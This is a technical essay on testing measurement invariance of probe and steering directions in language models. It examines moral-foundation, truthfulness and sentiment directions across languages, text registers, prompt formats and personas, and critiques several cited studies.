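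Sadeghi and Becker compared reading and steering on a range of directions between the mean difference, which estimates λ, and a regularised discriminant, which estimates the probe weights. They adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that all had the same side effect on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best directions for reading were close to the discriminant, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference had lower AUROCs, from 0.60 to 0.89, but the best directions for steering were closer to it. The best direction for reading differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

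A researcher could therefore test metric invariance by steering the model with the English mean difference while it processes Spanish text, and comparing the effect with that of the Spanish mean difference. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the output by about r·v, where r is the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. Equal effects show that r·λ is the same for both vectors. Like a probe, steering measures only one projection of the loadings, but that projection is the one that affects the chosen output. The vectors must keep their original lengths, as in any test of scale.

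Reading a model's activations and steering them can suggest different relationships between languages. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes to detect subject–verb agreement errors in 17 languages, using a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Transfer between languages fell as their grammatical distance increased, with a correlation of −0.66. But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probes did no better than guessing even in their own language, so there was nothing to transfer. Excluding these four weakened the correlation to −0.47. They were also among the five languages most distant from the rest, so excluding them narrowed the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself. Rahbar concludes that the design can't separate the effects of distance and bad probes.

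Steering worked across languages. On average, another language's direction increased the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by 2.85 nats (units of log-probability) more than a random direction of the same size. This advantage seemed to decline with distance between the languages. Treating the 272 ordered pairs of languages as independent gives p = 0.0006 for the decline, but the pairs come from only 17 languages, and a test that shuffles the languages instead gives p = 0.155. Comparisons across many groups must therefore resample the groups as well as the texts. The lack of a significant trend doesn't show that steering works equally well at all distances, which would again require an equivalence test.

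Cosine similarity only partly predicts steering effects. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that call external tools, compared directions from five languages in three models. Steering transferred best between Portuguese and Spanish, whose directions were the most similar in every model, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.95. But the model with the highest average cosine, 0.90, had the smallest steering effects, which the study attributes to the limited steering strength that this model could tolerate.

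Ying and colleagues also found in their study of truthfulness that domain-specific directions steered the model's answers better than the general direction, which made the answers slightly worse. A direction that predicts truth in every domain may have little to do with how the model chooses its answers. Researchers who claim a shared representation should report steering results as well as transfer results and the measurement tests in the table.

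| Test | Rung addressed | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probe in each group, with controls | Configural, in part | Whether the probes detect the same concept |
| Conflict cases that separate the concept from a rival | Configural | Whether an untested rival explains the readings |
| Noise-corrected cosine of mean differences | Metric: direction | Whether the scale is equal, or both directions share a confound |
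| Forward regression, product term | Metric: scale along the probe | Whether the loadings differ in directions orthogonal to the probe |
| Forward regression on anchor texts, group term | Scalar, along the probe | Whether the anchors really have the same latent value |
| Pair accuracy after transfer | Configural and metric, in part | How far the directions overlap; any offset |
| AUROC after transfer | Configural and metric, in part | How far the directions overlap; any common shift or rescaling |
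| Accuracy or J at a fixed threshold | All rungs together | Which rung failed, or whether failures cancel |
| Backward regression | Metric, scalar and strict together | Whether loadings, noise, intercepts or base rates cause a difference |
| Nested probes | Metric, scalar and strict together | Whether the loadings are equal, since the weights also depend on noise |
| Steering transfer | Metric, along directions that affect the output | Whether the intercepts or the rest of the loadings are equal |

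## What studies of moral probes show at each level

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained moral probes on plain sentences and tested them on short accounts of moral dilemmas. These two registers are groups in the sense used here, though the study doesn't use the language of measurement invariance. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that directions transfer between the registers but thresholds do not, which resembles metric invariance without scalar invariance. However, the published numbers also fit explanations in which metric invariance fails.

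### Six moral foundations in two registers

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, holds that moral judgments draw on a few basic concerns, called foundations. Reblitz-Richardson used six of them: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the pairs from handwritten examples.

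The study covers three open models: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. At each layer, the author averaged the activations over all tokens in a text and fitted a linear probe without a penalty on large weights.

The second register consists of 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, again with matched neutral sentences. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

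On plain sentences, every foundation's probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly at its best layer in the 1B model. (With so few sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.) On the dilemmas, the results depended on the score:

- Pair accuracy was above 95% for every foundation when the author used the probe weights as the direction. With mean-difference directions it averaged above 90%, and authority had the lowest value, at about 91%.
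- Youden's J at the original threshold was below 0.2 for authority and loyalty, while the care and fairness probes transferred well.
- Overall, the probes scored 61.3% as classifiers in the 1B model and 54.0% in the 7B model. If these figures are accuracies on equal numbers of moral and neutral texts, they correspond to a J of 0.23 and 0.08.

The evidence for configural invariance is fairly good by the standards of the field. Moral content is probably decodable in both registers, since new probes trained on the dilemmas averaged 94.2% accuracy at their best layers, although each had only about four test examples. Probes trained in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, had directions with a mean cosine of 0.013 with each other, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations. The similarity among the moral directions therefore doesn't come just from contrasting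 marked text with neutral text, though there was no comparable control for emotional tone.

The study's count of dimensions adds little evidence of configural invariance. The six directions span five principal components at every layer, which is the maximum possible after centring, and random directions also reach it. A better configural test would compare how the foundations relate to each other in the two registers, which would require a separate direction for each foundation in narrative text.

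### Three explanations for the failed threshold

Shared offsets do not affect pair accuracy, and it can stay high when directions only partly overlap, so several changes could produce high pair accuracy and a low J. The table shows three of these changes applied to the wrongness probe, with class means of 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 1.

| Change in narrative texts | Class means | Standard deviation | Pair accuracy | J at old threshold | J at best threshold |
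|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 1.5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Projections shrink to 40% | 0 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Loading vector turns by 73° | 0 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

For the turned vector, the residuals of the two texts in a pair correlate at 0.75, which is plausible because matched texts share a topic and much of their wording. All three changes reproduce the reported pattern for authority and loyalty, with pair accuracy above 95% and J below 0.2. But only the offset preserves metric invariance, because the loadings differ in the other two cases.

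Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low J to a miscalibrated threshold, but explains this by saying that "the absolute projection scale shifts between registers". Taken literally, a change of scale is a metric failure, and an experiment with noise gives this reading some support. The author added random noise to the activations and measured how much a probe tolerated before its accuracy fell below 60%. Probes for plain sentences tolerated a mean noise level of 5.02, and a probe for all the dilemmas together tolerated 3.81. When the author scaled the noise to the size of the activations, both reached the highest level tested, 10. The author concludes that the narrative texts have smaller activations.

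Smaller activations can also produce an offset. If every activation shrinks by a factor k, the expected projection becomes k(w·τ) + k(w·λ)η, so both the intercept and the loading change. Suppose neutral texts project to 10, texts about wrong acts project to 12, and the threshold is 11. If the activations shrink by 24%, the difference between the two noise levels, the means fall to 7.6 and 9.1, and the probe flags nothing. If the means had been 0 and 2 and the threshold 1, the same shrinkage would have reduced J only from 0.95 to 0.91. A modest change in scale can therefore look almost entirely like a shifted threshold, and the paper's two descriptions may both be right.

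Other evidence suggests that the directions differ. For each type of dilemma, Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much of the new probe's direction lies in the plane of the two relevant foundation directions. At the best layer, the plane contained 11.8% of the direction's squared length on average, compared with 4.4% for planes of unrelated foundations. A share of 11.8% means a cosine of about 0.34 with the closest direction in the plane. Even the span of all six foundation directions contains only 10.9% on average across layers.

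These figures show that pair accuracy can exceed 95% even when the best directions in the two registers aren't close. They don't prove that the loadings rotate, because they compare probe weights, which also depend on the residual covariance, and each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. A dilemma may also involve something that neither foundation contains, such as the conflict between them, and the author interprets most of the remaining 88% this way.

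The dilemma directions also formed a cluster separate from the foundation directions, but the separation disappeared when all the directions were projected onto the span of the foundations. Its disappearance is weak evidence that the underlying moral directions agree, because the projection discards about 90% of each dilemma direction, including most of any difference between the registers.

Finally, the dilemmas aren't anchor texts. The nurse breaks a rule out of compassion, so the text may contain less subversion of authority than a plain sentence about someone defying a superior for no good reason. If so, the projection should be lower, and the drop in J would reflect a real difference in η rather than a fault of the probe. Averaging over all tokens could lower the projection further, because the words about suffering dilute those about protocol.

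The following numbers would help to decide between the explanations:

1. For each foundation, the mean and standard deviation of the projections of moral and neutral texts in both registers. These would give the change of scale along the probe and the offset.
2. The AUROC and the best possible J on the dilemmas. A best J of 0.95 would make a large rotation unlikely, while a value near 0.45 would make an offset insufficient as an explanation.
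3. The cosine between mean-difference directions for the same foundation in the two registers, corrected for noise.
4. The offset on acts described in both registers, with raters checking that the two versions are equally serious.

The existing data are enough to calculate the projections, the AUROC and the best J. The paper cites an Appendix B.2 for the gaps between thresholds, but Appendix B has no such section and covers only the stability of the directions. The code and sentence pairs are public, and the main probing experiment on the 1B model takes about five minutes on a laptop, so someone could easily produce the missing results.

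### Resampled items and independent items

The study reports two other comparisons of directions, neither of which measures transfer to the dilemmas. One tests how much a foundation's direction depends on which training pairs are used. The author drew 32 pairs with replacement from the original 32, retrained the probe, and repeated this 200 times. In the 1B model, the mean cosine between the retrained directions and the direction from the full data ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 across layers and foundations. The author treats values above 0.8 as stable and finds that nearly all directions from layer 6 onwards are.

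This standard is too easy to meet, because each resample reuses the same pairs. For a mean-difference direction, suppose that the differences between the sentences in a pair were pure noise, with errors orthogonal across pairs. The expected cosine between a resampled direction and the full one would still be about √(32/63) = 0.71. More generally, if c is this cosine and r is the cosine between directions from two independent sets of 32 pairs, then approximately

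r = 2 − 1/c²

Values of 0.74, 0.80 and 0.85 for c then correspond to 0.17, 0.44 and 0.62 for r. The formula is only a guide here, because the study resampled trained probes rather than mean differences, but it suggests many of the directions are much noisier than they look. For the dilemma probes, with 16 training pairs each, the author lowered the standard to 0.7, slightly below the 0.72 that pure noise would give for a mean difference.

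The other comparison uses new texts. Reblitz-Richardson took 30 scenarios, five per foundation, from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists wrote and validated with human raters. In the 7B model, he estimated one mean-difference direction per foundation from these scenarios and another from the original sentences, then calculated the cosine between the two. At layer 12, the cosines were 0.21 for liberty, 0.20 for sanctity, 0.19 for care, 0.17 for loyalty, 0.14 for fairness and 0.07 for authority.

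The paper presents these positive values as evidence that the directions reflect the model's representations rather than one dataset. The values suggest that the two sets have something in common, but they fall far short of metric invariance. At layer 8, directions for different foundations had a mean cosine of 0.41 within the original set and 0.62 within the vignettes. Directions for two different foundations from the same set of texts were therefore more alike than directions for the same foundation from different sets. In a questionnaire study, this pattern would suggest that the scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

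Five vignettes give a very noisy direction, so the true cosines are probably higher. The vignette directions also all use the same neutral texts, which raises the cosines between them. The mean cosine between six non-moral concepts rose to 0.53 when they were all compared with the same neutral statements. A more informative test would compare every foundation in one set with every foundation in the other. If the probes measure separate foundations, the care direction from one set should have a higher cosine with the care direction from the other set than with the fairness direction, but the paper reports only the six cosines between matching foundations.

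The table scores the transfer from plain sentences to dilemmas.

| Rung | Main evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Probes work in both registers, and non-moral concepts lack the shared component | Partly supported |
| Metric: direction | Pair accuracy above 95%, but limited overlap with the dilemma probes | Some overlap; equality untested |
| Metric: scale | Narrative texts have smaller activations | Doubtful; gaps between class means not reported |
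| Scalar | J below 0.2 for authority and loyalty | Not supported; offsets not reported |
| Strict | Spread of the projections not reported | Untested |

### Moral directions across languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) looked for a moral direction in five languages. They put verbs with good and bad connotations into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and calculated a sentence embedding for each question. They took the first principal component of the averaged embeddings as the moral direction, scored other phrases along it, and compared the scores with ratings from an online survey.

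The method mostly failed on embeddings made by averaging a model's token activations. For XLM-R, a multilingual model, these embeddings gave correlations with human ratings of −0.30 in English and 0.10 in Chinese. The method worked after Hämmerl and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R to produce sentence embeddings. They also fine-tuned a separate single-language model for each language.

| Language | XLM-R and human ratings | XLM-R: correlation with English | Separate models: correlation with English |
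|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | | |
| Arabic | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Czech | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Chinese | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

These results support configural invariance, because the same phrases rank in much the same order across languages. They can't support scalar invariance or equal scales, because correlations don't depend on offset or scale, and the method also rescales the original verbs' scores to lie between −1 and 1. The study translated the verbs as well as the questions, which suggests it fitted a new direction in each language. If so, the correlations don't show whether the directions are equal either. Scores from the separate models correlate almost as strongly as scores from different languages within XLM-R, although the models share no coordinate system.

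High agreement between languages doesn't guarantee accurate measurement. German and Chinese agree more with English inside XLM-R than in the separate models, and Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that English may be interfering. A model that applied English norms to every language could pass an invariance test while missing real differences between speakers. The models also relied heavily on individual words and mishandled negation, so the direction may partly track the connotations of verbs.

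*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the foundations correspond to highly separable linear axes, which supports the assumption that a moral concept has a direction. Skórski found small AUROC gaps between English and Polish, but used a separate linear classifier for each language. The small gaps therefore show that moral content can be decoded in both languages, but don't show that the same direction works for both. The classifiers used embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual model that produces similar vectors for a sentence and its translation.

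Skórski also compared the overall geometry of the two sets of embeddings using centered kernel alignment, which was 0.86, where 1 means identical geometries. This measure doesn't change if one set is rotated or uniformly rescaled, so it can't test whether a moral direction has the same orientation or length. A small gap between languages also means little when decoding fails in both. In a collection of hate speech tweets, for example, the AUROC for care was 0.506 in English and 0.510 in Polish, both close to the chance level of 0.5.

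None of these studies applies an English moral direction to another language and reports the offset. A brief search found no other moral-probe study that does, so metric and scalar invariance remain essentially untested across languages.

### Moral judgments that change with the language

Language models' moral verdicts differ between languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in six languages. On a benchmark with labels from native annotators in each language, the average F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. But on a translated Chinese benchmark, Russian scored highest, at 0.51.

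Farid and colleagues argue that the native labels rule out translation as the main explanation for the English advantage. But annotators in different languages may differ in their standards or in how often they agree, so some of the gap could come from the labels. Even if the gap lies entirely in the models, a probe might not detect it, because a model could represent wrongness identically in English and Hindi but use that information less well when it writes its answer in Hindi.

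Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, partly separated these stages by giving models dilemmas in English or Chinese and telling them to reason in English or Chinese. Nine models completed all four combinations on 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. The researchers measured how much each model's share of "wrong" verdicts changed when one language changed and the other stayed the same.

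On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted this share by an average of 7.16 percentage points, while changing the input language shifted it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.88 and 3.34 points. Some models often failed to reason in English about the Chinese dilemmas. Among the models that complied well, the reasoning language still had 1.62 times the effect of the input language on those dilemmas.

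This matters for probes because many of them read the activation at the end of the text, before the model starts to reason. The reasoning can't affect that activation, but the instruction about which language to use can if it comes before the text. A probe can therefore be fully invariant even when the verdicts differ greatly. To find where the difference arises, a researcher could record the probe's projection in all four combinations and compare it with the final verdict.

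The average shifts also hide many changes to individual verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the input language and changing the reasoning language reversed similar numbers of verdicts, with a ratio between 0.82 and 1.15 for the eight models whose values appear in the paper. If changing the reasoning language moves the overall rate twice as far with about as many reversals, more of its reversals must go in the same direction, as they would after an offset, and fewer cancel out. A probe could do the same, so researchers should report the spread of the offsets across translated texts as well as their average.

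Li and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression of each model's verdicts on how strongly the dilemma involved each moral foundation:

log [P(wrong) / P(not wrong)] = β₀ + Σ β_d x_d

Here x_d is the strength of foundation d, measured as the median rating from five language models, and β_d is its effect on the verdict. The order of the coefficients was similar across language conditions, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88, but the intercept β₀ shifted. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep the same priorities across conditions but differ in how harshly they judge.

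The regression resembles a test for differential item functioning, with its intercept acting as the intercept and its coefficients as the loadings. But a rank correlation can't establish that the coefficients are equal, because it stays at 1 even if every coefficient doubles. Li and colleagues report a large spread in the size of the coefficients for Ernie, one of the Chinese models. The verdicts therefore raise the same problem as the dilemma probes, because the test of direction ignores scale and the remaining difference looks like a change of threshold. Logistic coefficients also shrink when verdicts become noisier, so unequal coefficients wouldn't prove that a model's priorities had changed.

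### Prompt formats and personas

The closest evidence on prompt formats comes from steering. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added morally relevant details to dilemmas, such as making the hostages in a kidnapping the reader's own family. In most of the 22 models they tested, such details made the model more likely to choose the action that breaks a moral rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. They asked each question in three equivalent forms, one of them a choice between options A and B, and averaged over the forms.

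Adding a family member may change the moral content, so a probe's reading can legitimately change. Switching from an A/B question to another form leaves the content the same, so a change in the reading would count as bias in an invariance test.

For one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Sauter and Schirmer calculated a steering vector from the difference between activations with and without the added detail, weighting each dilemma by how much the detail changed the model's choice. Adding the vector increased the effect of the details on 32 held-out dilemmas, and subtracting it reduced or reversed the effect. Vectors from the A/B form alone gave the best control. The other forms may have a different direction, a smaller scale or just more noise, but Sauter and Schirmer didn't compare the forms' vectors. They also restored each activation to its original length after steering, which makes the result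 hard to use as a test of scale. The evidence therefore reaches only the first rung, since it shows that the influence of context can be decoded and steered in one format.

None of these moral studies compares probe readings across personas, so they don't establish even that level of invariance for personas. The closest evidence is a behavioural experiment by Li and colleagues, who told the model it was a native Chinese speaker when they instructed it to reason in Chinese. Persona might therefore explain part of the effect of reasoning language. When they asked models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the shifts became smaller but didn't disappear.

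Personas and prompt formats should be easier to test than languages, because the researcher can use the same text in every group without translation. The steps for measuring an offset with translated anchors apply unchanged. The researcher should average activations over only the text's tokens, since the average would otherwise include the persona prompt's tokens. If the probe reads the last token instead, the prompt should end the same way in every condition.

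## Whether an invariant direction must be a direction for goodness

Suppose that the wrongness probe passes every invariance test. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a direction for wrongness or, with the sign reversed, for goodness:

1. A direction that represents goodness gives the same reading for the same act in every language and format.
2. This direction does so.
3. Therefore, this direction represents goodness.

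An invariant direction need not be a direction for goodness, because directions for other things could also be invariant. Emotional tone, social disapproval and the mention of harm all tend to accompany wrong acts, and translation preserves all of them. Meredith's definition of invariance requires only that the score depend on some latent variable W and not on the group, so a probe for emotional tone meets it if W is emotional tone.

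Moral labels may not reveal that a probe tracks negative tone instead of wrongness. If 95% of the texts about wrong acts and 5% of the neutral texts are upsetting, a probe for negative tone classifies most texts correctly, as the insult probe did. Spanish translations with the same tone give the same projections, so the group term and the product term of the forward regression are both zero. Checked translations are good for measuring an offset because they change little except the language, but this also means they can't separate wrongness from anything else that translation preserves.

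It is uncertain whether a real tone direction would pass. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used nine emotion stories to extract an axis from unpleasant to pleasant in each of several languages. The cosine was 0.47 between English and Spanish, 0.46 between Spanish and French, and 0.16 between English and French. Nine stories give noisy estimates, so the true cosines may be higher. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found cosines of 0.85 to 0.96 across five languages, but its vectors make a model detect emotions and need not show which emotion a text expresses.

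### Which rivals each rung removes

Passing the invariance tests is still evidence about what a direction tracks. Suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that a direction tracks wrongness, negative tone or English swear words. A direction for wrongness or tone would pass 80% of the time, and one for English swear words 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability of swear words falls from 33% to 3%, while wrongness and tone each rise to 48%. The pass makes wrongness more likely than before but doesn't help the researcher distinguish it from tone.

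| Rung passed | Rivals removed | Rivals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Configural, with controls | Different features in each group, such as insults in English and formality in Spanish | Any feature that accompanies wrongness in every group |
| Metric | Cues that work in only one language, or more strongly in one | Features that respond equally in every group |
| Scalar | Features that change with the group while the act stays the same, such as text length or the language itself | Features that translation preserves, such as tone, disapproval and harm |
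| Strict | Features that add more variation in one group than in another | The same features, if they vary equally |

To rule out the possibility that a probe measures some property other than goodness, such as tone, a researcher needs to compare groups of texts that differ in that property. English and Spanish versions of an angry post can't test for tone because both are angry. A court report and an angry post about the same theft do differ in tone, so if the probe gave them equal readings, it would be hard to argue that it measures tone.

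### A control for emotional tone

The main moral probe study leaves this question open. Reblitz-Richardson included sentiment among the six non-moral concepts, but measured only how similar those six directions are to each other. A sentiment direction could have almost no similarity to the directions for tense or grammatical number and still lie close to the moral directions.

Reblitz-Richardson identifies a control that would help, a matched set of emotional but non-moral texts, and states that the study did not run it. The set would pair positive and negative emotional sentences with matched neutral ones, built in the same way as the moral pairs. For example, a sentence about grief after a natural death could be paired with one of the same length and structure about a routine appointment. The researcher would project these texts onto the moral directions and compare the moral directions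 with newly trained emotion directions.

Adding calm descriptions of wrong acts completes the design. The table gives the mean projections that three different directions would produce.

| Text | Direction for wrongness | Direction for tone | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible act, calm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong act, calm | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Permissible act, upsetting | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong act, upsetting | 2 | 2 | 2 |

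A training set with only the first and last rows can't distinguish the three. With all four rows, the researcher can regress the projection on wrongness and tone together and compare both coefficients across languages. The same design works for the other rivals because they can also vary separately from wrongness. An earthquake causes harm without wrongdoing, and a crowd may cheer a beating or condemn a harmless marriage.

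The probe could respond to tone and still accurately track the model's moral assessment, because tone may influence that assessment. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added positive or negative emotions to moral situations while keeping the act the same. Models rated acts as more acceptable when the added emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative, and these shifts reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no judgments. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift.

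Remorse could help distinguish a direction for negative tone from one for how harshly the model judges an act morally, because remorse is unpleasant but made the models more lenient. Adding remorse to a text should raise the projection on the tone direction and lower it on the moral one.

A direction could also represent evaluation in general. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared moral judgments with judgments of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. They wrote pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and kept the 227 that passed a check by five annotators. In 14 models, they had already identified ten attention heads (components that move information between words) that changed the answer to moral prompts. These heads carried the same share of the effect for the other kinds of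 judgment as for moral ones, with a ratio of 1.00 and an interval of 0.92 to 1.07. When the prompt did not contain the word "morally", the share was also the same for phrases about something good or bad that merely happened to a person.

These results concern attention heads. The models did represent which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the annotators' answer on 81–92% of prompts. A specifically moral direction may therefore exist, but a probe that contrasts wrong acts with neutral ones might not find it. Rudeness and bad workmanship could also raise the projection onto the probe's direction, in every language. Liga and colleagues released their pairs, so researchers can test this.

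An invariant direction could also track moral vocabulary instead of goodness. In one of the models, internal features that seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the last word. Their mean activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the prompt ended in "typically" instead of "morally". If only the moral texts in a training set contain moral vocabulary, a probe could detect that vocabulary instead, and translations would preserve it as well.

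### The strict judge

The first premise of the argument is also doubtful. Suppose a text about someone who keeps a €20 note found in the street has a projection of 0.8. The researcher then tells the model to play a strict judge, and the projection rises to 1.5, above the threshold. Either the instrument has shifted, or the model now represents the act as worse.

Whether the rise is bias depends partly on how η is defined, as with translated anchors. If η is the wrongness of the act itself, the persona can't change it, so the rise is bias. If η is how wrong the model represents the act as being, the persona may change it, and a good probe's reading should change too. A direction for goodness could then give different readings for the same act under different personas.

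Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, ran a similar experiment with political personas. They trained three kinds of morality classifier on Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, using uncontroversial acts such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on new acts of this kind and stayed accurate when the model responded as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. But their outputs for contested acts changed with the persona. For stances that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability they assigned to "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the classifier.

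A common offset can't explain this, because readings of liberal stances moved the other way. A reversed loading can't explain it either, because it would also have reversed the readings of uncontroversial acts. The change is therefore specific to the contested content, which leaves two explanations. The classifiers may be biased on those topics, or the model may represent the acts differently under each persona.

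The relations between concepts also changed. The cosine between the conservative-to-liberal axis and the bad-to-good axis was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative persona. A configural test that used political identity as a reference concept would fail here, although we would expect this change if each persona approves of its own side. Kindness stayed close to goodness under both personas, so it would be a better reference concept. Steering effects also matched the active persona's geometry better than the other persona's, which suggests that the changes affect the model's answers.

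Evidence about truth suggests the opposite. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompting or even fine-tuning a model to play historical figures did not substantially change its internal representation of truth, even though a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. Kozlowski and colleagues, however, found that truth readings of contested political claims depended on the persona. They read the activation just before the model's response, where persona effects are largest, so their classifiers may partly track the answer the model is about to give in character.

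Four checks would help to interpret the strict judge's reading:

1. Project texts that involve no conduct, such as a weather report. A strict judge has no reason to find rain worse, so an equal rise of 0.7 would indicate a shifted intercept.
2. Train a new probe under the judge persona on acts that lenient and strict people judge alike. If it also reads the €20 case as worse than a default-persona probe does, relative to those acts, the old probe's calibration is not the cause.
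3. Describe a strict judge in the prompt, but tell the model to answer as itself. An equal rise would suggest that the direction responds to the mention of a judge or of disapproval.
4. Steer the projection back to 0.8. If the verdict becomes lenient again, the model probably uses this direction when it judges.

Even if all four support a real change, the model may represent only what the judge would think of the act, without itself assessing the act as worse.

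The second check also needs acts whose moral status is the same for every persona, and researchers can't simply take these from human labels. Kozlowski and colleagues used a language model to guess which contested stances each side would endorse, and state that these guesses are not ground truth. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of moral scenarios in which annotators largely agreed on 687 cases and had no consensus on the other 680. Using only the agreed cases would leave out those on which languages and personas are most likely to differ. It would also make rivals harder to detect, because acts that everyone condemns tend to be harmful, upsetting and socially disapproved of all at once. Agreement also shows only that the annotators share a standard, since people who all accept an unjust custom would label it as permissible.

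In GYROval, models choose between two legitimate actions, neither of which is marked correct. Their scores reflect how often they choose each side of a value dimension. The ranking of the models stayed similar across roles, topics and languages, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Researchers can therefore test a ranking's stability without moral labels, but they can't tell from that stability which quantity the ranking measures.

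### Invariance or links to outside variables

Survey researchers have a similar dispute over whether indices that compare values across countries need to pass invariance tests at all. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, defends the tests and reports that his models for one such index failed to converge because there was too much non-invariance. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, responds that researchers who insist on "internal coherence" reject indices with strong "external linkages" to the variables they should relate to.

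In *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published in 2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues attribute much non-invariance to the arithmetic of closed scales. If 50% of a country's respondents agree with a yes-or-no item, its variance is 0.25. If 98% agree, the variance is 0.02, and the item can hardly covary with anything. The loadings then look unequal even if people in both countries understand the item the same way. On this view, an index can fail the tests because countries really differ. They also found that non-invariance did not harm the index's links to other variables, and they consider those links more important than invariance.

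Predicted probabilities have a ceiling. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 95% only to 99.3%. The classifiers in the persona study already rated nearly all liberal moral stances as acceptable by default, so the liberal persona had little room to raise those ratings. Projections and log-odds have no fixed maximum, which makes them better for these comparisons. It also means that a ceiling cannot explain why a probe's projections fail the tests.

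Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle closed scales. Their main objection is that links to outside variables are informative only if the scores are already comparable. For example, suppose posts in ten languages have the same average wrongness, but coarse slang raises the projections in some of the languages. If users of those languages also report more posts to moderators because of the slang, the offsets alone will make average projections correlate with report rates, and this correlation could be mistaken for validation.

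Simulations support this objection. In *The mismeasure of comparability*, shifted intercepts inflated correlations between countries when the bias went in the same direction as the construct, and reduced them when it went the other way. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree with Welzel that a narrow use of factor analysis can mislead, but show that biased scores can still correlate with other variables as expected. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, argue that non-invariance is an artefact when group averages differ on closed scales.

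Welzel and colleagues treat a value index as formative, meaning that its items define it, as a basket of goods defines a price index. Meuleman and colleagues find the theoretical case for this insufficient. If wrongness were formative, the projection w·h would be wrongness by definition. Scores would be comparable across languages because the weights are the same, but no evidence could show that the probe had scored a text wrongly.

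For a moral probe, Welzel's approach requires an outside variable that indicates wrongness, and every obvious candidate has a problem. Human ratings vary between cultures, criminal sentences partly measure social disapproval, and the model's own verdicts change with tone. The probe's scores may also correlate only weakly with such variables. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which a model's probed values correlated with its own ratings of the corresponding actions at only about 0.1 to 0.3. Without an agreed outside variable, a researcher can't use these correlations to excuse a failed invariance test. Meuleman's approach puts the invariance tests first, but passing them shows only that the scores are comparable, not what they measure.

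A researcher can combine the two approaches by choosing outside variables for which the rival explanations predict different results, and by testing how the projection relates to those variables within each language, where a constant offset has no effect. For example, bilingual raters could score the severity of wrong acts described in equally calm texts. If the projection rises with severity in both English and Spanish, tone can't explain the result, even if the intercepts differ. Harm could still explain it, so the researcher would also need acts that differ in wrongness but cause the same harm, such as deliberate and accidental injuries.
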